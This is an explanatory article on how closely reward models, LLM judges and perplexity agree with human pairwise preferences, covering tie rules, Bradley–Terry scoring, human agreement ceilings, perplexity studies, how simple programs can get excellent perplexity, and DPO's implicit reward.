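# Reward models, LLM judges and perplexity as predictors of human pairwise preferences

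## What is a human pairwise preference, and how is agreement with it measured?

A human pairwise preference is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect hundreds of thousands of these choices to rank models and train new ones. Reading and comparing answers takes people time, so developers and researchers often use an automated signal instead. Three signals are common. A reward model is trained on earlier human choices to score answers. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Each signal is a useful substitute only to the extent that it agrees with human choices, and the measured agreement depends a good deal on who made those choices and how the researchers calculated it.

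Suppose someone asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Answer A is "Six minutes from the boil, then into cold water so it stops cooking." Answer B is "Boiling times for eggs vary with size, altitude and personal taste. Most people boil eggs for somewhere between four and twelve minutes." The person votes for A.

A reward model would score each answer separately, perhaps 2.1 for A and 1.3 for B, and the answer with the higher score would count as its choice. An LLM judge would receive the prompt and both answers and write a verdict, usually with reasons. With perplexity, a language model computes how probable each answer's words are, given the prompt, and the more predictable answer (the one with lower perplexity) counts as the choice. That could easily be B, because it consists of stock phrases, and the choice would then disagree with the person's.

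### Where the votes come from

Some votes come from paid annotators. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to produce data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt instead of voting on one pair at a time. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. This is an efficient way to collect data, but 36 pairs from one person's view of one prompt provide much less information than 36 separate votes. The contractors also had to guess what the writer of each prompt had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could be wrong.

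On an open voting site, the person who writes the prompt also votes on the answers. The best-known such site, Chatbot Arena, began in April 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting until one looks better, and learns the models' names only after voting. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. It was later renamed LMArena and then, on 28 January 2026, Arena, when it reported an audience of more than 5 million people a month. The basic procedure has changed little, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

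Visitors to such a site are volunteers, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose preferences may differ from those of other users. Human votes can also show position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Since March 2026 the site has converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model comparisons, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that votes in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. The votes also favoured models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them when it computes its rankings.

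### Ties and the measure of agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which a signal picks the answer the person picked. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the standard formula:

Agreement = (number of items on which the signal's result equals the person's) / (number of items)

The same formula measures agreement between two people, with the second person's choices replacing the signal's. Random guessing gives 50% agreement on average, so a signal with 60% agreement is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

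Voters often call a pair a draw, which the coin-toss baseline doesn't allow for. Chatbot Arena gave its voters a "tie" button and another for "both are bad". *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three public sets of Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. A researcher can leave those pairs out, which keeps the baseline at 50%, or treat a tie as a third verdict, which lowers it to 33%. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. On the first turn, two voters agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when they were included. The people and answers were the same in both cases, so an agreement figure means little unless the tie rule is reported with it.

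A third convention, used for win rates between two models, counts a tie as half a win for each side. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) expresses model A's win rate as the probability that A is better plus half the probability of a tie. This figure doesn't show how often the models tied. A win rate of 63% could mean 63 wins and 37 losses in 100 comparisons, or 26 wins and 74 ties.

A tie appears to be weak evidence that two models are equally good. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat it as such evidence, moving the two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When Tang and colleagues let four rating systems ignore draws when updating, the systems predicted later votes, draws included, slightly better on average, by a relative 0.5% to 3%. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest prompts, and on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made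 almost no difference. GPT-4.1, not people, rated the difficulty, so those ratings are rough. But the result makes sense: if someone asks for the capital of France, two very unequal models will both say Paris. Leaving ties out therefore tilts a dataset away from easy factual questions, where there was little to prefer.

Much of the disagreement between annotators is over whether to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, a study from November 2026, human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. Among the five annotators kept as the reference, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a decisive vote. When both people picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. (Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so it can't be compared directly with a raw percentage.) People seem to disagree less about which answer is better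 than about whether the difference is big enough to matter.

### From votes on pairs to a ranking of models

Most work on preferences turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score s and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The two egg answers score 2.1 and 1.3, so A leads by 0.8 and has a 69% chance. If the reward model's scores are right, about three people in ten would vote for B. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

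The items can be single answers, as when developers train a reward model, or whole models, as on Arena. In both cases, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The model assumes that one score per item is enough, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, it predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1. Human votes may not follow this pattern, so Chiang and colleagues computed their margins of error with a method that remains valid in large samples when the assumption fails.

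The basic formula also does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena's early rating method counted a tie as both a win and a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* adds an explicit model of ties, which fits the votes significantly better.

Sorting models by such scores gives a system ranking. Because the scores are estimates, Arena publishes each model's position in the sorted list along with the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose plausible range of scores lies entirely above its own.

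To compare a signal with people at this level, researchers rank models once by the signal's choices and once by human votes, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Rank correlation differs from pairwise agreement, and either can be high while the other is low. When Tang and colleagues used models' current ratings to predict the next decisive vote, they were right only about 61% to 70% of the time. The ratings were not at fault, because if one model truly wins 60% of its comparisons with another, ranking it higher is correct but still fails to predict 40% of the votes.

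Whether a signal's errors are random or consistently favour one model matters more to a ranking than how many errors there are. If a signal reverses the human verdict at random on 30% of pairs, its agreement with people is 70%, and it gives the 60% model a win rate of 0.6×0.7 + 0.4×0.3 = 54%. That still puts the model ahead, given enough pairs. A second signal might have 85% agreement but always err in the other model's favour, perhaps because that model writes longer answers. It would give the 60% model a win rate of 45% and rank the two models in the wrong order.

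Two groups of voters can disagree on many individual pairs and still prefer the same model overall. Chiang and colleagues had experts vote again on 160 Arena comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models. The experts disagreed with the original Arena visitors on 17% to 27% of the pairs, but both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo in more than three quarters of its comparisons with each opponent.

### How often people agree with one another

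A signal's agreement with people needs to be compared with how often people agree with each other. An early figure for this comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which paid labellers chose between two summaries of a text. The most recent comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which experts with at least a master's degree chose between much longer research reports written by AI systems. The two figures are nearly the same, although the studies are six years apart and the tasks are very different.

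| Study | Who compared what | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid labellers, summaries, no ties | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors who produced the training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other contractors, hired without screening | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mostly graduate students, MT-Bench first turn, no ties | 81% |
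| Chiang and colleagues | Two experts, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | 89.8% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Two experts, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts, 5,651 pairs of research reports | 71.4% |

Other studies report lower agreement between people, such as 67.0% in *HREF* (2024). The older studies used answers from models that developers have since replaced, but their figures still measure agreement between people, and the results don't suggest that this agreement has increased over time.

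Much of the spread in agreement probably comes from how close the two answers are. The summarisation researchers measured how often labellers agreed with the researchers' own votes. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same model, and the easiest were between a weak model's sample and a summary written by a person. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, because an obviously bad report would have taught their system little. This probably helps explain why their experts often split. Since there is no single level of human agreement that a signal ought to reach, human agreement has to be measured on the same pairs as the signal.

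Screening the voters did not obviously increase agreement. In the InstructGPT data, unscreened contractors agreed with one another more often than screened ones did, and the paper gives no reason. More careful voting does seem to reduce disagreement caused by missed factual errors. Chiang and colleagues asked their experts to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes a pair, and attributed most of the gap between visitors and experts to errors the visitors had missed. The experts disagreed with each other mostly over prompts with no single right answer, where a case existed for either side, and more careful voting will not remove those disagreements.

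Voters are also sometimes willing to change their votes. When a voter's choice on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning, and the voter was willing to switch in 34% of cases.

### What noisy votes do to a signal's score

In the same MT-Bench votes, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues use a small example to explain how a judge can agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that picks A matches two of the three voters, so its agreement with humans is 2/3.

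The effect is easy to work out in general. Call the answer that most people would choose the majority view, and suppose each person matches it 80% of the time. Two people agree when both match it or both depart from it:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Now take a signal that predicts the majority view perfectly. Against single votes it scores only 80%, because one vote in five goes the other way. A signal that matches the majority view 85% of the time scores

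0.85×0.8 + 0.15×0.2 = 0.71

The signal beats the second person's 68% agreement even though it disagrees with the majority on 15 of every 100 pairs. In this model, "better than human agreement" means only that a signal matches the majority view more often than one ordinary person does, which is a fairly low bar.

The calculation assumes that, once the majority view on a pair is known, one person's departure from it carries no information about whether another person, or the signal, will also depart from it. It also treats every pair as equally hard, whereas real pairs vary and close calls split everybody. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on 36% of the pairs and the other 64% are coin tosses. Two people still agree 0.36 + 0.64×0.5 = 68% of the time, as before, but the best possible signal also scores 68%, because nothing can predict a coin toss. Human agreement of 68% is therefore compatible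 with a ceiling anywhere from 68% to 80%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides a little evidence, from one subset of one task, which suggests that a good signal could agree with a person more often than another person does. Replacing one labeller's vote with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard, 72% agreement would mean that each person matches the majority view 83% of the time. A majority of three would then match it 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs, assuming researchers vote much as labellers do. If people instead all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, pooling three votes would have gained nothing. The observed 77% is close to the 78% expected if all pairs were equally hard.

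Zheng and colleagues tried to measure the ceiling directly by comparing individual voters with the majority of voters on the same question, and found 90% agreement on the first turn. Their comparison of GPT-4 with people covers 1,343 first-turn votes on 821 comparisons, including ties. That is about 1.6 votes per comparison, so the "majority" was often one or two people, and it appears to have included the voter being tested. The 90% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. With two voters per question and a split counted as half an agreement, 81% agreement between people would produce 90.5% agreement with the majority.

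The same reasoning applies to the 2026 figure. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% as a practical upper bound for an automated signal, but on these assumptions it is the lowest value the ceiling could take. Against single votes, the ceiling could be as high as 83%. Their test labels are less noisy because each is the majority vote of at least three experts, and against labels from exactly three the ceiling could reach 92%.

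## How often does perplexity pick the answer people prefer?

When people compare two reasonably fluent answers, perplexity picks the one they prefer only slightly more often than chance. In tests from 2024, it did so about 50% to 56% of the time, while two people usually agree on roughly 70% to 80% of such pairs. Published figures for perplexity and its close relative, total likelihood, range from 23% to 95%, but researchers have used these names for different measurements, and some of their datasets contained no human votes on the pairs.

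### From token probabilities to a choice

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a finished answer, a computer runs the answer through the model and notes the probability the model gave to each token that did come next. The log-likelihood of an answer y to a prompt x is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

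log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. Perplexity takes the average per token, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

Perplexity = exp(−log p(y | x) / T)

Suppose answer A has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and answer B has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The arithmetic is easiest in bits, where each halving of the probability costs one bit:

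- A costs 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits in all, or 1.5 per token, so its perplexity is 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.
- B costs 8 × 1 = 8 bits in all, or 1 per token, so its perplexity is 2^1 = 2.

Total likelihood picks A, whose probability of 1/64 is four times B's 1/256, but perplexity picks B. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

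The two rules treat length differently. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so total likelihood can never rise as an answer grows, and short answers tend to win. Perplexity removes this penalty by averaging over tokens, and can even reward padding. Eight more tokens at a probability of 0.9 each would cut B's perplexity from 2 to about 1.5, whether or not they added any information. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which artificially predictable text gets excellent perplexity, although three of four LLM judges ranked it below the output of every trained model in the comparison.

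Some papers report "length-normalised likelihood", the average log-probability per token. Choosing the answer with the higher average always gives the same result as choosing the one with the lower perplexity, because perplexity falls as the average rises.

### Perplexity of a human-written answer

*HREF* (December 2024) tested perplexity alongside LLM judges and human annotators, and perplexity did about as well as guessing. However, the test measured each competing model's perplexity on a third answer, written by a person to the same instruction, rather than on the two answers that people had compared. The model with the lower perplexity counted as the winner.

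The test set had 438 instructions in 11 categories, from brainstorming to reasoning over tables of numbers. For each instruction, answers from four models, sampled from a pool of 32, were each paired with an answer from Llama-3.1-405B, which gave 1,752 pairs. Two of the four sampled answers were longer than the Llama answer and two were shorter, so length alone could not identify the better answer. Each pair received four annotations from people who had not seen the human-written answer.

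| How the winner was chosen | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2% |
| Perplexity of the human-written answer | 50.3% |
| Always the shorter answer | 53.2% |
| Word overlap with the human-written answer | 60.3% |
| Best plain LLM judge (Llama-3.1-70B) | 66.2% |
| Another person | 67.0% |

These are leave-one-out figures. The researchers removed one of the four annotations and checked whether the method's verdict matched the most common verdict among the other three. They repeated this for each annotation and averaged the results. For the human figure, they used the removed annotation in place of the method's verdict.

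As in the MT-Bench votes, this comparison favors a method over a single person. When the four annotators split two and two, removing one annotation leaves a two-to-one majority for the other answer, so the removed annotation never matches the majority. A method matches it in two of the four possible removals, whichever answer it picks. The judge's 66.2% is therefore probably further from human performance than it looks.

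Annotators could also call a tie, and did so 4.9% of the time. Random choice never produces a tie, which probably explains why it scored a little under 50%, and perplexity has the same limitation. The researchers had to drop some pairs from the perplexity test because the necessary probabilities were not available for OpenAI's models. Even with all 1,752 pairs, chance could move a score near 50% by about two points either way, so 50.3% is no evidence that perplexity beats guessing. Results by category ranged from 42.1% on classification to 59.7% on reasoning over numbers, but an average category has only about 160 pairs, so much of that range could be noise.

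The human-written answers contained useful information, since counting the words and phrases each candidate shared with them matched people's preferences 60.3% of the time. Perplexity didn't capture that information because it was calculated without the candidates. If a model gives a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next, its perplexity on the human-written text is the same both times. The competing models also divide text into tokens differently, which distorts a per-token average. If two models each need 24 bits to encode a text, but one splits it into 8 tokens and the other into 12, their perplexities are 8 and 4. The HREF result is therefore weak evidence about the perplexity of the candidate answers.

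### Perplexity of the answers people compared

Scoring both candidates under a single model avoids these problems. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, using open models ranging from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset and counted how often the preferred answer had the higher likelihood. Some of the models had already gone through preference tuning, further training on examples of preferred and rejected answers. Even after this tuning, most of those models gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood in under 60% of pairs.

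The ranges below cover the 14 models for which Chen and colleagues list results, tuned and untuned together.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Total likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness), test split | Crowdworkers' choices | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Alpaca Farm, ties removed | Several human raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | Reddit upvotes | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
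| Stanford Human Preferences, training split | Reddit upvotes | 35.1–35.9% | 56.3–60.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic labels | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |

Total likelihood picked the preferred answer less often than chance on every dataset of human judgements. On the Reddit test pairs, it was right only about one time in four. This is probably because total likelihood tends to favour shorter answers, while preferred answers tend to be longer, as Chen and colleagues note.

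Perplexity removes most of this handicap, but most of its HH-RLHF figures are indistinguishable from 50%, given a sampling error of about three points either way with 1,000 pairs. The Reddit figures are harder to explain, because perplexity was well below 50% on one split of the dataset and well above it on the other, a gap too wide to be sampling error. The Reddit labels are also an indirect measure of preference, since a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than another and still collected more upvotes.

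A harder test used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked four answers to each prompt. Ranking the answers by perplexity matched GPT-4's full order for 2.1% to 3.5% of prompts. Random guessing would match it about 4% of the time, since four answers can be ordered in 24 ways.

Preference tuning barely changed how often models picked the preferred answer. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, one model (Tulu 2 7B) picked it 51.8% of the time before tuning and 51.4% after. Chen and colleagues also tuned models themselves and tracked individual training pairs. At the point where a 2.8-billion-parameter model did best on held-out data, tuning had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had originally put in the wrong order. They calculated that perfect tuning on true human preferences would typically have brought the models above 90% on Alpaca Farm, so likelihoods could in principle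 carry much more information about preference than they do. They used this kind of accuracy to study what preference tuning does, and don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

Two years later, *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) reported much higher figures with the same per-token average. Li used 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models that pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. Li scored the answers with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in four sizes, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

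| Model size (parameters) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

Agreement rose with model size. Instruction tuning raised it at every size, although the gains at the two smallest sizes were within the margin of error. Putting the prompts into Qwen's own chat format raised the tuned 3-billion-parameter model's agreement from 72.3% to 77.2% but hardly changed the base version's. Agreement was highest on pairs of computer programs and lower on pairs about safety, refusals and adversarial prompts. Li says this agreement does not show that likelihood is the same as preference, since familiar style, formatting and length can all make an answer likelier without making it better.

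### Ratings of single answers

Perplexity does better when people rate texts for how well they are written. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) used eight datasets in which people had separately rated qualities such as fluency, relevance and logical correctness. They compared perplexity with three kinds of prompt: a bare request for a quality score, a request naming the quality to score, and a full scoring guide. On criteria of textual quality, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

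The picture is more mixed when the results are grouped by dataset:

| Dataset | Material | Perplexity | Bare request | Full scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | Knowledge and problem-solving | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| TheNextChapter | Stories | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Hanna | Stories | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| TopicalChat | Dialogue | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
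| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| InstruSumm | News summaries written to instructions | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Roscoe | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Perplexity did clearly worse than prompting on dialogue and reasoning, where a reader has to check an answer against something outside the text. Across four open models, perplexity's correlation with TopicalChat's groundedness ratings was between 0.01 and 0.11, compared with 0.15 to 0.30 when the same models were simply asked for a rating.

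Perplexity's lead on textual quality is also less reliable than it looks. For one criterion, harmlessness, its correlation with the human ratings is 1.000. Real ratings almost never produce a perfect correlation, so the figure probably rests on very few rated answers (any two points lie on a straight line). The plain average across all seven criteria is 0.55 for perplexity and 0.49 for the best kind of prompt. Without harmlessness, the averages are 0.47 and 0.45. Perplexity still has a real strength on a few surface qualities, above all readability, where it reached 0.73 and no prompt did better than 0.34.

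Whether perplexity beats prompting also depends on the judge. For Mistral, a small model, perplexity did better than any of the prompts. For the larger Llama 3 70B, it did about as well as the bare request and worse than the more detailed prompts. GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt reached 0.47 across all criteria, while no model's perplexity got above 0.33. Judges have improved a lot since 2024, so a repeat of the study would probably favour prompting more.

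None of these correlations can be converted into a rate of pairwise agreement, because a dataset of ratings mixes answers to prompts of varying difficulty. An easy prompt can lead to text that is both predictable and highly rated, which raises the correlation. In a pairwise comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so its difficulty doesn't help choose between them.

### Why the results differ so much

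HREF measures perplexity on a different text from the other studies. Chen and colleagues and Li made the same calculation on the same kind of text, but still got about 50% to 56% on human votes and 62% to 77% on RewardBench. Most of this gap must come from the pairs themselves rather than from better scoring models. The smallest model in Li's test, with half a billion parameters, did better on RewardBench than any of the 7-billion-parameter models did on HH-RLHF or Alpaca Farm.

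In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared two answers from chatbots built on the same kind of large model and picked the one they found more helpful. Both answers were usually fluent, and the choice often came down to content or taste. In much of RewardBench, by contrast, the way a pair was built determines its label. The code pairs, for example, match a working program with a buggy version of it. A model trained on a lot of correct code will give the bug a low probability, so the working program gets the lower perplexity. But perplexity is a poor guide on the adversarial pairs, where many of the rejected answers read well but miss what the prompt asked for.

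The synthetic GPT-J pairs are the clearest case of an easy test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, picked the labelled answer 81.5% of the time by perplexity, so the difference between the answers must be visible in the surface of the text. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, GPT-2 scored 49.9% and the much larger Llama 2 7B scored 52.1%, so using a stronger model gained almost nothing. On RewardBench, base models with 7 billion parameters scored 11 points higher than those with 0.5 billion. Greater knowledge of language and code seems to help when the rejected answer contains an error, but very little when both answers are acceptable and differ in ways that matter to a reader.

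The mix of pairs in each dataset could explain why agreement differs between the two studies, even if perplexity is no better a signal in one than in the other. Suppose perplexity picks the preferred answer 95% of the time when the worse answer has a flaw that shows in its wording, and 50% of the time otherwise. Agreement would then be 54% in a dataset where 9% of the pairs have such a flaw, and 77% in one where 60% do. Real pairs don't divide so neatly into these two groups.

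Close pairs are difficult for other signals too. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared these judgements with perplexity under 56 language models, with six reward models and with four LLM judges. All three kinds of signal correlated much less with the human judgements on pairs that annotators considered similar in quality, and on pairs they disagreed about. Some of this drop would occur with any signal, because noise makes up more of the variation in the average human judgements when the clear differences are removed.

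## Why does likely text differ from preferred text, and can likelihood be corrected?

A language model learns to predict text that people have written, so a high likelihood mostly means that an answer resembles common text. People choose between answers based on other qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. The best-known correction scores an answer by the difference between its likelihood under a model tuned on preferences and its likelihood under one that isn't. This works fairly well when one answer contains a known error, but early models used this way predicted human votes barely better than chance.

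### What a high likelihood means

Mercury is the closest planet to Earth on average, because Venus spends much of its time on the far side of the Sun. But far more texts name Venus as our nearest neighbour, so a language model asked which planet is closest on average may well assign Venus a higher likelihood than Mercury.

Likelihood also measures a particular wording rather than the idea it expresses. Suppose a model assigns 60% of its probability to the right answer and 40% to a wrong one. If the right answer can be phrased in ten equally likely ways, each phrasing gets 6%. If the wrong answer is a stock phrase with only one wording, that wording gets the full 40% and scores higher than any phrasing of the right answer.

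Li warns that gaps in log-likelihood are sensitive to rare tokens, so a single unusual token can also decide a comparison. A correct but obscure surname with a probability of 1 in 100,000 lowers the log-likelihood by nearly 17 bits, about as much as 17 tokens with a probability of one half each. Repetition raises likelihood, because a phrase is easier to predict once it has appeared. A model also tends to score text in its own style highly, because it builds its answers from tokens to which it assigns high probability.

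Even a perfect model of human writing would have this problem, because the most likely text isn't typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which nobody would expect to see. That sequence has a perplexity of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, while an ordinary sequence with 60 heads has a perplexity of 1.96. Likewise, a program that always produced the scoring model's most likely passage would get a better perplexity than one that sampled passages from that model.

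Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that human ratings of quality rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern they called the "likelihood trap". Meister and colleagues (2022) suggested that good text carries about as much information as ordinary human writing, and that people dislike text with much more or much less. Current models fall into obvious loops less often than models did then, but the coin example doesn't depend on how good the model is.

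### Good perplexity from nonsense

The October 2026 version of *Hacking Generative Perplexity* describes how easily a program can exploit this. The paper studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Computing the exact likelihood of a text under such a model is usually impractical, so researchers measure the perplexity of the model's passages under an older model, typically GPT-2 Large.

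The researchers wrote four simple programs that need no training, only counts of common tokens and phrases:

- The first picks every token at random from the 64 most common.
- The second fills half a passage with random picks from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies that half.
- The third runs through the 400 most common tokens in order and starts again when it reaches the end.
- The fourth strings together five-token phrases, picked at random from the 5,000 most common.

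The table compares these with real web text and some of the study's twelve trained models. The last column is a rating calculated from the verdicts of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an LLM judge, where higher is better.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 2553 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 19.3 | 1691 |
| Cycle of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 679 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 20.7 | 2026 |
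| Conventional language model | 35.3 | 1681 |
| Random half, then a copy | 40.8 | 727 |
| Random common phrases | 60.7 | 1294 |
| Random common tokens | 99.9 | 709 |
| MDLM (diffusion model) | 110.5 | 1505 |

The cycling program always produces the same output, a repeating list of tokens that begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". It probably scores well because the list repeats within each passage, which makes the next token easy to predict from the second cycle onwards. Shorter lists, which repeat more often, reached perplexities of 4.7 to 7.1, far lower than real text. Researchers often report the variety of tokens within a passage to guard against repetition, but a list of several hundred different tokens also passes that check.

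Four LLM judges compared the passages, seeing each pair in both orders. Three of them rated all four programs below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, did not, but it declared a tie in 93% of comparisons, nearly always because it judged both texts to be bad, so its ratings differ very little.

In a narrower human check, nine people made 300 usable comparisons between 35-word openings from the twelve trained models and real text. The researchers left out the four programs because their text was obviously incoherent, so the human votes do not test the gaming directly, but they do show how perplexity performs without it. The judge's ranking of the twelve models had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. Perplexity did just as well, with a correlation of 0.66 calculated from the published ratings. The human ranking is rough, since each source appeared in fewer than 50 comparisons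 and real text came only third.

This looks much better than the near-chance agreement of perplexity on pairs of chatbot answers, but the task was easier because some of these generators write fluent paragraphs and others drift into nonsense, so fluency separates them. The largest disagreement was over CoBit-M, which ranked first of the twelve by perplexity and ninth by human votes.

### Comparing likelihood under two models

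An answer's likelihood depends on its length, how common its wording is and many other things that have little to do with preference. If a developer tunes a model on human choices, the resulting change in an answer's likelihood should predict human preferences better than the likelihood itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a preference-tuning method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, formalises this idea and needs no separate reward model.

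The derivation starts from the usual goal of preference tuning. We have a reference model π_ref, normally the model before tuning, and a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The tuned model π should earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average is over answers sampled from π, and the constant β sets the price of moving away. For each prompt, the best possible model is

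π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, solve the equation for r and substitute it into the goal. The goal then becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, a measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. Solving for r gives the implicit reward:

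r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to both answers in a pair and cancels. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

P(A beats B) = σ(β log[π(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)])

DPO trains π to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under this formula. Anyone with both models can then use the formula to judge new pairs.

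Take two answers with these log-likelihoods:

| Answer | Tuned model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| B | −30 | −31 | 1 |

B has the higher raw likelihood, at about 22,000 times the probability of A under the tuned model, but A has the higher log-ratio, at 6 compared with 1. B may be shorter or more conventional, which would raise its likelihood under both models, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes most of its advantage. Changing β changes only the margin by which A wins. With β = 0.1, the rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred.

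The example also shows why tuning alone doesn't fix raw likelihood. Chen and colleagues derive what a perfectly tuned model would do if a share a of people preferred answer A:

π(A | x)/π(B | x) = π_ref(A | x)/π_ref(B | x) · [a/(1 − a)]^(1/β)

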